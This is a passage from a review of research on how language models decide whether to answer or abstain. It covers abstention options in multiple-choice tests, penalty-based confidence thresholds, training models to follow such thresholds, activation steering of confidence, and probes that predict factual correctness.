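Ling and colleagues then removed the third option from the questions on which the models had abstained. The models got about 66% of them right, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. The researchers conclude that the models could have answered all along, but the usual correction for guessing, (0.66 − 0.5)/0.5, gives only about 32% as the share of these questions that the models could solve. On the rest, they may have been as uncertain as their abstention suggested. Whether a model should answer with a 66% chance of being right also depends on how bad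 a mistake would be, which the prompt did not specify.

The logic tests are unusual because their full versions include conclusions that the premises neither prove nor disprove, for which "Unknown" is the correct answer. A model that chooses "Unknown" may be misjudging the premises rather than admitting ignorance. This would explain why, when the researchers asked the models to account for their abstentions, the models attributed 95–100% of them to the question.

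Adding an "Unknown" option to four-option tests of science, medicine and general knowledge changed accuracy by at most 2.9 points, and no model chose it more than 2.5% of the time. GPT-5.4-nano got 24% of the MMLU questions wrong without the option, but chose "Unknown" on only 2.4% of them when it was available. For factual questions in this format, the models abstained too rarely.

### "None of the above", "I don't know" and "I need assistance"

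How often a model declines to pick an answer also depends on how the option to decline is worded. *CLEAR* (Guo, Yan and colleagues, 2026) replaced the right answer in medical multiple-choice questions with "None of the above", "I don't know" or "I need assistance". Choosing any of these replacements would avoid a wrong diagnosis. On average, the 17 models chose "None of the above" most often and "I need assistance" least often. On difficult clinical cases with three wrong options, GPT-5.2 chose "None of the above" just over 50% of the time, "I don't know" 25% and "I need assistance" 20%. Random guessing would select the replacement 25% of the time.

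Guo and colleagues suggest that models avoid options that give them less authority. Part of the difference could also come from what the phrases mean. If a model can identify all three diagnoses as wrong, "None of the above" is correct and "I don't know" may be false. "None of the above" tests whether a model can reject every diagnosis listed, while "I don't know" tests whether it reports uncertainty. Neither explanation justifies choosing a wrong diagnosis.

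The researchers also offered both phrases together, telling the models to choose "None of the above" if they could confidently rule out every diagnosis and "I don't know" if they were too uncertain. Across three sets of questions, the models chose "I don't know" only 5–9% of the time on average and a wrong diagnosis 52–71% of the time. Adding "I don't know" had no consistent effect on GPT-5.2's errors. When it answered directly, its wrong choices rose by 3 points on the clinical cases and fell by 2 on exam questions. When it reasoned step by step, they fell by 6 points on the clinical cases and rose by 7 on exam questions. GPT-5.2 answered only 400 questions in each set, so some of these changes may be noise.

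Kim and Jung (2026), in *Penalty-Framed No-Valid-Option MCQA*, varied the instruction around the reply "ABSTAIN" but kept the reply itself the same. They removed the right answer from mathematics questions and looked only at questions that a model had consistently answered correctly beforehand. The table shows how often, in percent, three of the models chose one of the remaining wrong options.

| Model | Told only about the penalty | Told to abstain if uncertain | Told that no option may be valid |
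|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3.0-Flash | 31.2 | 32.5 | 9.1 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 41.1 | 48.2 | 27.6 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 75.7 | 65.0 | 45.5 |

An instruction about uncertainty may not help a model that is sure of its own solution and assumes that one of the options must match it. The explicit warning corrects that assumption, but even with it, GPT-5 chose a wrong option 10% of the time and Claude Sonnet 5 did so 19%. This error may be more common outside mathematics. GPT-5-mini's rate was 13% on the mathematics questions and 42% on a smaller set that covered many subjects.

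### Current frontier models

In *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers*, Wilcox, Gao and colleagues (2026) tested eight models on 194 questions about Arctic research findings. Each question had four answers and the option "I abstain from answering". In a second version of the questions, the researchers replaced the right answer with another wrong one. The table gives percentages for five of the models. The percentages for right and wrong answers are estimates based on the paper's combined scores.

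| Model | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Abstained, right answer replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Astra | 34 | 3 | 63.0 | 74.1 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 44 | 20 | 36.1 | 46.9 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 40 | 19 | 41.3 | 47.5 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 56 | 38 | 6.4 | 10.3 |
| ChatGPT 5.6 Sol | 58 | 42 | 0.2 | 2.1 |

Astra gave the fewest right answers about the Arctic, and 5.6 Sol gave the most. But Astra was right more than 90% of the time when it answered, and 5.6 Sol was right less than 60% of the time. The usual correction for guessing would lower 5.6 Sol's score from 58% to about 43%. Astra might also have got some of its unanswered questions right if it had been required to answer them, so the results don't show which model has stored more of these findings.

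Replacing the right answer raised abstention by 5 points on average, and the increase was statistically significant only for Astra and Fable 5.1. This small increase doesn't necessarily mean that the models failed to notice the replacement, since a model that had never encountered a finding would have good reason to abstain in both versions. Language models wrote and checked the questions without expert review, so abstention may sometimes have been a sensible response to a flawed question.

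### The threshold behind a penalty

Most of these prompts don't specify how sure a model should be before it answers. A scoring rule can settle this. Suppose a right answer earns one point, a wrong answer loses c points and abstaining earns nothing. If p is the chance that the model's answer is right, the average score from answering is

p − c(1 − p) = p(1 + c) − c

This is above zero only if p > c/(1 + c), so the model should answer only above that confidence threshold. Calling the threshold t and solving for c gives the penalty that a chosen threshold requires:

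c = t/(1 − t)

| Threshold t | Penalty c | Average score from answering with an 80% chance of being right |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.6 |
| 0.75 | 3 | 0.2 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −1.0 |

If wrong answers lose no points, the threshold is zero and a guess can never lower the score. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai et al., 2025) argues that common training and testing methods have this flaw and so encourage guessing. It proposes stating a threshold in the prompt. In the version that later experiments used, a right answer earns 1, a wrong answer earns 0 and abstaining earns t. Answering then earns p on average, so the model should again answer only if p is greater than t.

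The proposal fits the view that a boundary exists only relative to a way of asking. A model that followed the rule perfectly would answer one set of questions at a threshold of 0.5 and a smaller set at 0.9, and a researcher could report both. The smaller set would lie entirely within the larger one, because an answer with more than a 90% chance of being right also has more than a 50% chance. A researcher can therefore detect some failures to follow the rule without knowing how confident the model really is.

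### Whether models follow a stated rule

Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, gave ten models, including GPT-5-mini and Gemini-3-Flash, penalties of up to 100 points for wrong answers. At 100, a model should answer only if it is more than 99% sure. The questions came from GSM8K (school mathematics), GPQA-Diamond and Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard test of specialist knowledge and reasoning. The models almost never abstained at any penalty, and their stated confidence stayed about the same. Telling them to use that confidence when deciding whether to answer made almost no difference.

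Kim and Jung also found that raising the penalty from half a point to two points changed the rate of wrong choices by at most 1.5 percentage points. This is weaker evidence that models ignore penalties, because a right answer in their test earned four points. The confidence threshold for answering was therefore c/(4 + c), where c is the penalty, which is 11% for the smallest penalty and 33% for the largest. A model that was fairly sure of a wrong option would have chosen it in every version.

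Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, separated the effect of the threshold from the effect of naming a way to abstain. Moon tested four small open models, each at three stages of its later training, on 500 short factual questions. Some prompts stated the rule in Kalai and colleagues' wording, at one of several thresholds, and others left it out. Some prompts also included the line "Reply with only your answer, or with 'I abstain'." The table shows the percentage of questions on which the models abstained. The Qwen3-14B results are from an additional test.

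| Model | Extra line? | No rule | t = 0.5 | t = 0.75 | t = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the 12 versions | No | 4 | 24 | 20 | 19 |
| Average of the 12 versions | Yes | 54 | 93 | 91 | 92 |
| OLMo 3 7B | No | 12 | 80 | 70 | 68 |
| OLMo 3 7B | Yes | 58 | 97 | 97 | 98 |
| Qwen3-14B | No | 7 | 19 | 17 | 19 |
| Qwen3-14B | Yes | 42 | 63 | 66 | 66 |

At a threshold of 0.75, the extra line raised the average abstention rate from 20% to 91%. Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 barely changed the abstention rate with the line and lowered it by 5.5 points without the line. Other wording changes at 0.75 also had a larger effect than the threshold. Two paraphrases of the rule produced abstention rates of 35% and 10%, and a line that permitted abstention without giving a threshold produced 55%.

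A model could abstain more than 90% of the time at all three thresholds without ignoring them, if it gave almost all its answers less than an even chance of being right. Without the extra line, however, the 12 versions sometimes abstained at a lower threshold and answered the same question at a higher one, which no fixed level of confidence can explain. This happened on 13.5% of the questions on average, and on 40% for the worst version. Random variation in decisions could account for some of these reversals, and stating a different threshold might itself have changed a model's confidence.

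Poor knowledge of their own accuracy can't fully explain the models' behaviour either. In another test, Moon showed the models one of their own answers, stated the probability that it was right, and asked whether to give it or abstain. On a scale where 0 means ignoring the threshold and 1 means following it exactly, the 12 versions averaged 0.037. Qwen3-14B did better, at 0.46, but raising the threshold hardly changed how often it abstained on ordinary questions. A model may be able to compare two numbers in a prompt without applying that comparison to its own answers.

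These results differ from those of Kalai and colleagues' own test. Moon reports that the four frontier models in that test abstained more as the threshold rose, although at 0.75 and 0.9 they all scored lower than if they had abstained every time. Moon also cites an experiment in which large models responded to the threshold but applied it badly, with GPT-4o abstaining on 47% of questions when the threshold was only 10%. The results may disagree because Wang and colleagues stated only the penalty, so the models had to work out the threshold themselves. Yet when Moon restated the rule as point penalties, the small models abstained about as often as before (24% compared with 20%). Differences between the models and the questions may therefore matter more than how the rule is written. Testing this would require giving current frontier models both versions of the rule on the same factual questions.

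### Applying the threshold outside the model

A researcher can also make the model answer every question, get an estimate of its confidence in each answer, and let a program discard answers whose confidence is below the threshold. Wang and colleagues did this with stated confidence, and it raised every model's score on Humanity's Last Exam at penalties of 10 or more. GPT-5-nano's score rose from −0.69 to almost zero on a scale adjusted for the size of the penalty.

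Wang and colleagues conclude that models have useful information about their own uncertainty but don't act on it. That is only partly true of this test, because all ten models scored below zero even with the program's help, and abstaining on every question would have scored zero. Most were far too confident. GPT-4.1-mini, for example, stated an average confidence of 91% but was right on a small fraction of the questions. On GPQA-Diamond, where models were right more often, the same procedure gave nine of the ten models a positive average score across all the penalties.

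Moon instead estimated confidence from the probability that a model assigned to its own answer being true, and adjusted the estimate using questions with known answers. The program then kept 46% of the answers at a threshold of 0.5, 17% at 0.75 and 4% at 0.9. At 0.5, this scored clearly better than the "I abstain" line. But the adjustment did not always carry over to new questions. When it was made on TriviaQA and applied to PopQA, the result at 0.75 was worse than abstaining on everything. Using a program guarantees that coverage never rises with the threshold, but the reliability of the answers it keeps depends on the confidence estimates.

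### Training models to follow a threshold

An obvious way to teach a model the rule is reinforcement learning with the penalty t/(1 − t), using many different thresholds t. An earlier attempt produced models that behaved almost the same at every threshold. He, He and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets*, trace this failure to a step in GRPO, a common training method. GRPO generates several responses to each question, subtracts their average reward from each reward, and divides the result by the standard deviation of their rewards.

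Suppose that four of eight responses are wrong and the other four abstain. At a threshold of 0.5, wrong responses score −1 and abstentions 0, so the average is −0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.5. After the adjustment, wrong responses count as −1 and abstentions as +1. At a threshold of 0.9, wrong responses score −9, so the average is −4.5 and the standard deviation is 4.5, but the adjusted values are still −1 and +1. The larger penalty can change the adjusted values only in groups that contain right answers, wrong answers and abstentions, and these groups were rare.

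He and colleagues left out the division, which makes the values −0.5 and +0.5 at the lower threshold and −4.5 and +4.5 at the higher one. Very high thresholds could then dominate the training, so the researchers gradually scaled down the rewards at those thresholds. By the end, a right answer earned 1 − t and a wrong one lost t. The average score from answering is then p(1 − t) − (1 − p)t = p − t, so the model should still answer only if p is greater than t.

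Two Qwen3 models were trained on 30,000 mathematics and general-knowledge questions, with thresholds from 0 to 0.9 given in the prompt. As the threshold rose from 0.1 to 0.9, the smaller model's abstention rate on eight tests rose from about 19% to 49%. Its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from about 68% to 81%, still below the 90% requested. These figures imply that right answers fell from about 55% of all questions to 41%, and wrong ones from 26% to 10%. Changing the threshold therefore lowered the model's apparent knowledge by 14 percentage points. At a threshold of zero, the model got about as many questions right as one trained in the ordinary way, so learning to abstain caused little or no loss of knowledge.

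The training worked much less well for recalling obscure facts. On SimpleQA Verified, the larger model got only about 8% of the questions right when it had to answer. Across ten thresholds from 0 to 0.9, its accuracy on the questions it chose to answer fell short of the threshold by an average of 37 percentage points, almost exactly the same as for the ordinarily trained model. It lost fewer points overall than that model, which suggests that it answered fewer questions, but its answers were hardly more reliable because it had not learned to tell which facts it knew.

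Moon also tried to train a model to follow thresholds, with less success. After training on examples at thresholds of 0.5 and 0.9, OLMo 3 7B answered 31% of questions at 0.5 but only 17% at 0.3, where it should have answered more. Training at four thresholds put the rates in the right order. Moon's result may differ from He and colleagues' because of the training method, the much smaller set of questions or the small number of thresholds. The models also lost most of their learned caution when Moon added "Keep your reply to a few words" before the question. At a threshold of 0.75, the model trained at two thresholds went from answering 1% of questions to more than 90%, and the version trained at four thresholds also went back to answering almost everything.

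## Whether a stable confidence signal lies beneath changing answers

A model that answers a question under one prompt and abstains under another may have the same confidence in its answer both times. The second prompt may only have raised the confidence threshold for answering, which would shift the measured knowledge boundary.

If most changes in answers came from a shift in the threshold for answering, researchers could measure the model's confidence and ignore the threshold. That would strongly support the view that each model has a knowledge boundary of its own. In the grid of ten facts, a higher threshold would explain why the model abstained on fact 4 when the prompt allowed it to. It wouldn't explain facts 6 and 7, which the model answered in both multiple choice and free form but got right in only one format.

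### Confidence before the model can abstain

Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, tested four models in four phases. They turned 1,000 SimpleQA questions into multiple-choice questions with four options. In the first phase, the models had to pick an option. The researchers took the probability each model gave to its chosen option and used another 1,000 questions to rescale it to match the model's accuracy as closely as possible. They also showed each model its own answer and asked it to rate its confidence on a ten-step scale from "No chance" to "Almost certain".

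In the second phase, the same questions came with a fifth option, which the models were to choose if they saw no clearly correct answer. GPT-4o chose it 57% of the time. Its confidence in the first phase predicted when it would abstain. When its confidence was ten points lower, its abstention rate was about 12 points higher. Question difficulty and topic were much weaker predictors.

The researchers then fitted a curve for the chance of abstaining at each level of confidence. A model's natural threshold is the confidence at which this chance is 50%. Gemma 3 27B's threshold was 38.6%, so it tended to answer even when it was more likely to be wrong than right. Gemma shifted gradually from abstaining to answering as its confidence rose. On a question of average difficulty, its fitted chance of abstaining was 62% at 30% confidence and 23% at 60% confidence.

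GPT-4o's natural threshold for answering was 77% confidence. If both models were 60% sure of an answer, Gemma would usually give it and GPT-4o would usually abstain. A test that counted only right answers would then make Gemma appear to know more, although the two models were equally sure.

These results are correlational, because the researchers measured confidence without changing it. GPT-4o's abstentions were not very selective. It answered 64% of the questions correctly when it had to answer, but only 30% when it could abstain. If its answers to the other questions were the same in both conditions, it would have correctly answered about 60% of the questions it abstained on, compared with 69% of those it chose to answer.

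### Changing the signal

The third phase used activation steering, which alters a model's activations as it runs, to test cause and effect. The researchers selected 25 questions on which Gemma strongly preferred its best answer to the abstention option and 25 on which it had little or no preference. They subtracted the second group's average activations from the first group's. Adding the resulting pattern to Gemma's activations should make it more confident, and subtracting it should make it less confident.

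Without steering, Gemma abstained on about 28% of 500 new questions. The strongest steering towards low confidence raised this to 66.5%, and the strongest steering towards high confidence lowered it to 7.0%. Because the researchers controlled the steering, this is causal evidence that the pattern affects abstention. Gemma answered far more questions under the high-confidence steering than under the low-confidence steering, and its accuracy on those it answered was only slightly lower, at 54% compared with 59%. Right answers therefore rose from about 20% of all questions to about 50%, although the parameters stayed the same.

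It is less clear that the pattern represents confidence in an answer. The researchers chose the 50 questions partly by how probable the abstention option was, so the pattern may also represent a tendency to choose that option. They deliberately used second-phase activations so that the pattern came from the setting in which they applied it. Taking the pattern from the first phase, when no model could abstain, would better separate the two explanations.

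Kumaran and colleagues also estimate that 67% of the steering's effect came from a shift of confidence from the abstention option to the real answers, and 26% from a change in how Gemma turned confidence into a decision. This split depends on statistical assumptions that the steering does not test. Gemma also always picked the most probable option, so it abstained whenever the abstention option was the most probable. A measure that includes that option's probability was therefore bound to explain much of the effect.

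### Changing the threshold

In the fourth phase, the researchers prompted the models to choose the fifth option if their confidence was below a stated threshold, which ranged from 0% to 100%. All four models abstained more as the threshold rose. This effect is causal because the researchers set the threshold, but the link between first-phase confidence and abstention is correlational.

The researchers also calculated how much weight each model gave its own confidence relative to the stated threshold. A model that followed the instruction exactly would have a weight of 1, since ten more points of confidence would offset a threshold ten points higher. Gemma's weight was 0.66, so ten more points of confidence offset only 6.6 points of threshold. Under the rule fitted to Gemma's responses, when it was 80% sure, it was equally likely to answer or abstain at a stated threshold of about 54% for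 the hardest questions and about 62% for average ones. It should have answered in both cases because its confidence was above the threshold.

| Model | Abstained in phase 2 | Natural threshold | Weight on own confidence in phase 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 56.6% | 77% | 1.80 |
| DeepSeek 671B | 82.0% | 74.2% | 1.05 |
| Qwen 80B | 43.8% | 67.5% | 1.49 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 27.2% | 38.6% | 0.66 |

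Gemma's weight applies to one selected prompt. With the wording that worked for the other models, Gemma abstained on fewer than 5% of questions until the stated threshold reached 80%. The researchers had another model write 20 paraphrases and used the one that made Gemma abstain every time at a threshold of 100%. The rule a model follows can therefore depend heavily on wording, as it did for the small models that Moon tested. Measuring Gemma's confidence under both prompts would show whether its confidence had changed along with the rule.

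### How much the confidence itself moves

Gemma's confidence was only partly stable even between the first two phases, which differed in the extra option and the instruction that came with it. Its highest confidence in a real option correlated across the two phases at 0.58 for questions it answered in the second phase and 0.40 for those it abstained on. Its leading answer changed on 23% of the questions it answered and 33% of those it abstained on. Qwen was more stable, with correlations of 0.78 and 0.61. A moving threshold is therefore only part of the explanation, because the new prompt also changed which answers the models favoured and how strongly.

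Kumaran and colleagues measured confidence using a rescaled probability and the model's own rating, in both cases only for an option chosen from four. The two measures correlated at only 0.32–0.43, and each helped predict abstention even when the other was known. Neither predicted very well whether an answer was right, with an AUC of 0.63–0.75 for the rescaled probability and 0.53–0.60 for the model's rating.

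Gemma's activations just before it answered predicted both measures fairly well, but those at the end of the question, before it had processed the options, predicted neither. In this test, the confidence signal arose only once the options appeared. Free-form questions have no options, so the experiment can't show that the same signal guides free-form answers.

### Confidence before a free-form answer

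In *No Answer Needed*, Moreno Cencerrado, Hawthorne and colleagues (2025) recorded a model's activations at the end of free-form TriviaQA questions. They averaged the activations for questions the model went on to answer correctly and subtracted the average for those it got wrong. This gives a direction in activation space, and a new question's position along it predicts whether the model will answer correctly. In models that sometimes replied "I don't know" without being told they could, a question's position along this direction also correlated with that reply.

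In Kumaran and colleagues' study, activations from the question alone predicted neither measure of confidence, so a model's confidence in choosing an option may differ from its confidence in recalling an answer. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues also used different models and questions, and they predicted correctness, not confidence. A fair comparison would ask one model about the same facts in both formats.

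A measure of *query-level uncertainty* estimates, before a model starts to answer a question, whether it can answer it. In *Query-Level Uncertainty in Large Language Models*, Chen, de Melo and colleagues (2025) make this estimate without training a classifier. They ask the model whether it can answer the question accurately and read the probability of "Yes" from its activations without letting it reply. They average the probabilities from many layers and several positions near the end of the prompt, giving the most weight to the last layer and position.

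For Phi-3-mini (3.8 billion parameters), this average had an AUC of 0.65 on TriviaQA. A score based only on how predictable the question's words were to the model reached 0.62, so the method could be detecting much the same thing, how familiar the question looks. Chen and colleagues also count a question as inside the boundary if one greedy answer is right, so their score predicts whether the model will answer one wording correctly, rather than whether it has stored the fact.

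### Ranking answers inside the model

In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman and colleagues look for knowledge that a model's answers don't reveal. They pair each right answer to a question with each plausible wrong one, and measure the model's knowledge of the fact as the share of pairs in which the right answer scores higher. An external score may use only the probabilities the model gives to words, while an internal score may also use its activations.

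One example is the question "Which company is Volvo B58 produced by?" The B58 is a bus made by Volvo Buses, but BMW makes an engine with the same name. The table gives two scores from Gemma 2 9B for each of six answers. The internal score comes from a linear probe trained to recognise right answers.

| Answer | Right? | Probability of generating it | Internal score |
|---|---|---|---|
| BMW | no | 0.761 | 0.024 |
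| Volvo | yes | 0.012 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | no | 0.001 | 0.065 |
| Stellantis | no | almost 0 | 0.002 |
| BMW engines | no | almost 0 | 0.028 |
| Volvo Buses | yes | almost 0 | 0.465 |

Two right answers and four wrong ones make eight pairs of a right and a wrong answer. By probability, "Volvo" ranks above three wrong answers and "Volvo Buses" ranks above none, so the external score is 3/8. The probe ranks both right answers above all the wrong ones, so the internal score is 8/8. By this definition, the model knows the fact perfectly even though the probe gave "Volvo" only an 8% chance of being right, because the score depends only on the ranking.

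In the full experiment, the researchers asked three open models about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors, and sampled 1,000 answers per question. The internal score beat the best external score by a relative average of 40%, equivalent to a rise from 0.50 to 0.70. The gap was 57% for Gemma and 14% for Llama. The best external score was always the probability of "True" when the researchers showed the model an answer and asked whether it was correct. Asking in another format can therefore recover part of what a model fails to produce.

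On 9% of questions, the probe ranked a right answer first even though the model had never generated it. These make up about one in six of the questions for which all 1,000 of the model's answers were wrong. With 50 different wrong answers, a random ranking would put the right one first only about 2% of the time. However, these right answers came from a database while the wrong ones came from the model, so differences in style might have helped the probe.

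The definition averages a model's score over every paraphrase of a question, but the experiment used only one wording per fact, so it can't show whether the internal ranking is more stable than the answers when the wording changes. Averaging could also hide large differences in score between paraphrases.

Some of the apparent knowledge may come from the probe rather than the model. The probe learned from labelled answers to about 2,000 other questions, so it could have picked up which kinds of company or author tend to be correct answers. Keeping the test facts out of its training stops it from memorising them, but not from learning these patterns. Running the same procedure on a model with random parameters, as Zhong and colleagues did for searched prompts, would show how well a probe can do when the model has stored no facts.

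### Knowing a fact or knowing the subject

A probe may detect that a model has a lot of information about a subject, rather than that it has the particular fact. Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* that probes mostly do this. A model that says Barack Obama was born in Chicago is using a real link between Obama and the city, where he lived for years. Its activations may look much the same as when it recalls a true fact about him.

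To test this, they blocked the flow of information from the subject's name to the point where the model answers. They labelled an error *associated* if the block changed the model's output more than it did for the average correct answer, and *unassociated* otherwise. For Llama-3-8B, 16% of the errors were associated.

| Signal in Llama-3-8B | AUC, correct answers vs unassociated errors | AUC, correct answers vs associated errors |
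|---|---|---|
| Probe on the last token | 0.93 | 0.69 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.86 | 0.49 |
| Wikipedia page views of the subject | 0.87 | 0.48 |

Page views alone did nearly as well as Cheang and colleagues' probe on unassociated errors, which supports the familiarity explanation. Aijaz and colleagues' probe did far better than article popularity, but page views are a crude measure of what a model has learned about a subject. Cheang and colleagues' probe scored 0.69 on associated errors, which also suggests that the activations contain some information about correctness. These errors were a deliberately hard test, selected because they depended on the subject as strongly as correct answers do.

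The same problem affected training. Cheang and colleagues trained the model to decline questions that had produced unassociated errors. It then declined 82% of new questions of that type, but only 28% of questions that had produced associated errors. It also declined about 30% of the questions it had previously answered correctly.

*Inside-Out* ranks answers to a single question, which partly avoids the problem because the model's familiarity with Obama is the same for every candidate city. This doesn't help if the probe scores Chicago highly as his birthplace because the model strongly associates the city with him.

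### Applying a probe to new questions

A probe that detects a general signal should work on questions unlike those used to train it. The direction that Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues found with TriviaQA also predicted success on questions about cities, birth years and Olympic medals. It beat a classifier given only the question text, so it wasn't just tracking topic difficulty. It failed on school mathematics problems. Familiarity could explain this pattern too, since a model is more likely to know the birth year of someone who appears often in its training text.

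Other tests gave mixed results. In *How Well Do Pre-Generation Answer Error Probes Transfer?* (2026), the average AUC of probes on Gemma-3-4B fell from 0.62 to 0.56 on new sets of medical questions and from 0.76 to 0.71 on new sets of reading questions. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) reports that, on new datasets, a probe on a Llama model kept 81% of its advantage over always guessing the more common result, while probes on Gemma and Qwen models did worse than that guess.

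*Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs* (Bhandari, M R and colleagues, 2026) tried to stop probes from relying on features such as answer length. The researchers added "True" or "False" after a model's answer and trained the probe to detect whether the added word was correct. Right and wrong answers appeared equally often with each word, so length alone couldn't predict the label. Probes trained this way on TriviaQA reached AUCs of 0.68–0.74 on HaluEval and 0.57–0.68 on PopQA, a set of questions about mostly obscure subjects. They did better than probes trained in the usual way in five of six comparisons.

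But a probe could still combine answer length with the added word. If right answers tend to be shorter, "True" will usually be correct after a short answer and "False" after a long one. Non-linear probes can learn such combinations, which might explain part of their advantage over linear probes in this study.

Bhandari and colleagues also applied their probes to the end of the answer, without the added word. The probes worked on Gemma, were near chance on Llama and failed on Qwen. They had learned to compare an answer with a word that was now missing, so the failures are weak evidence that the signal had disappeared.

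### What transfer could settle

A probe can fail on new material even if the activations contain the information it needs. In *The Confidence Manifold* (2026), probes trained on TruthfulQA scored only 0.18–0.47 on HaluEval, where chance is 0.5, but a new probe trained on HaluEval reached 0.99, so the activations did contain the information, in a different direction. That score is high enough to suggest that the new probe may also have learned how the wrong answers were written. Training on several datasets at once improved transfer a great deal, though such a probe could learn a separate clue for each dataset instead of one general signal.

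Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, altered true and false statements with typos, stray punctuation, unusual word order and translation. They retrained their probes after every change, so a fall in accuracy can't come from a probe fitted to the old text. The probes became worse at separating true from false as the statements became less like ordinary text, even for questions that the model answered correctly in their original form. Negating the statements made little difference, although earlier researchers had found that probes trained on affirmative statements failed on negated ones. The signal was therefore present in negated statements, and the earlier failures came from the probes.

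This is the strongest evidence here against a signal that stays the same under every wording. However, Haller and colleagues did not test natural paraphrases, and badly garbling a statement can make it harder to understand as well as harder to judge. They also had the models read complete statements rather than recall answers.

None of these studies trained a probe on free-form answers and tested it on multiple-choice questions about the same set of facts, or the reverse. A researcher could train a probe on half of the facts in free form and test it on the other half in multiple choice. Including two facts about each subject, one that the model usually gets right and one that it usually gets wrong, would control for the model's familiarity with the subject. If the probe could tell the two kinds of fact apart in both formats, the formats would share a signal tied to individual facts. If it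 failed on multiple choice, the researcher would have to train a new probe on those questions to learn whether the signal was missing or had only changed direction.

Even successful transfer wouldn't show that the signal affects whether the model answers. To test that, a researcher would need to apply a steering pattern found in one format to the other. If a pattern found with free-form questions also changed how often the model abstained in multiple choice, without much changing which of the real answers it chose, a shared confidence signal would be the most likely explanation.
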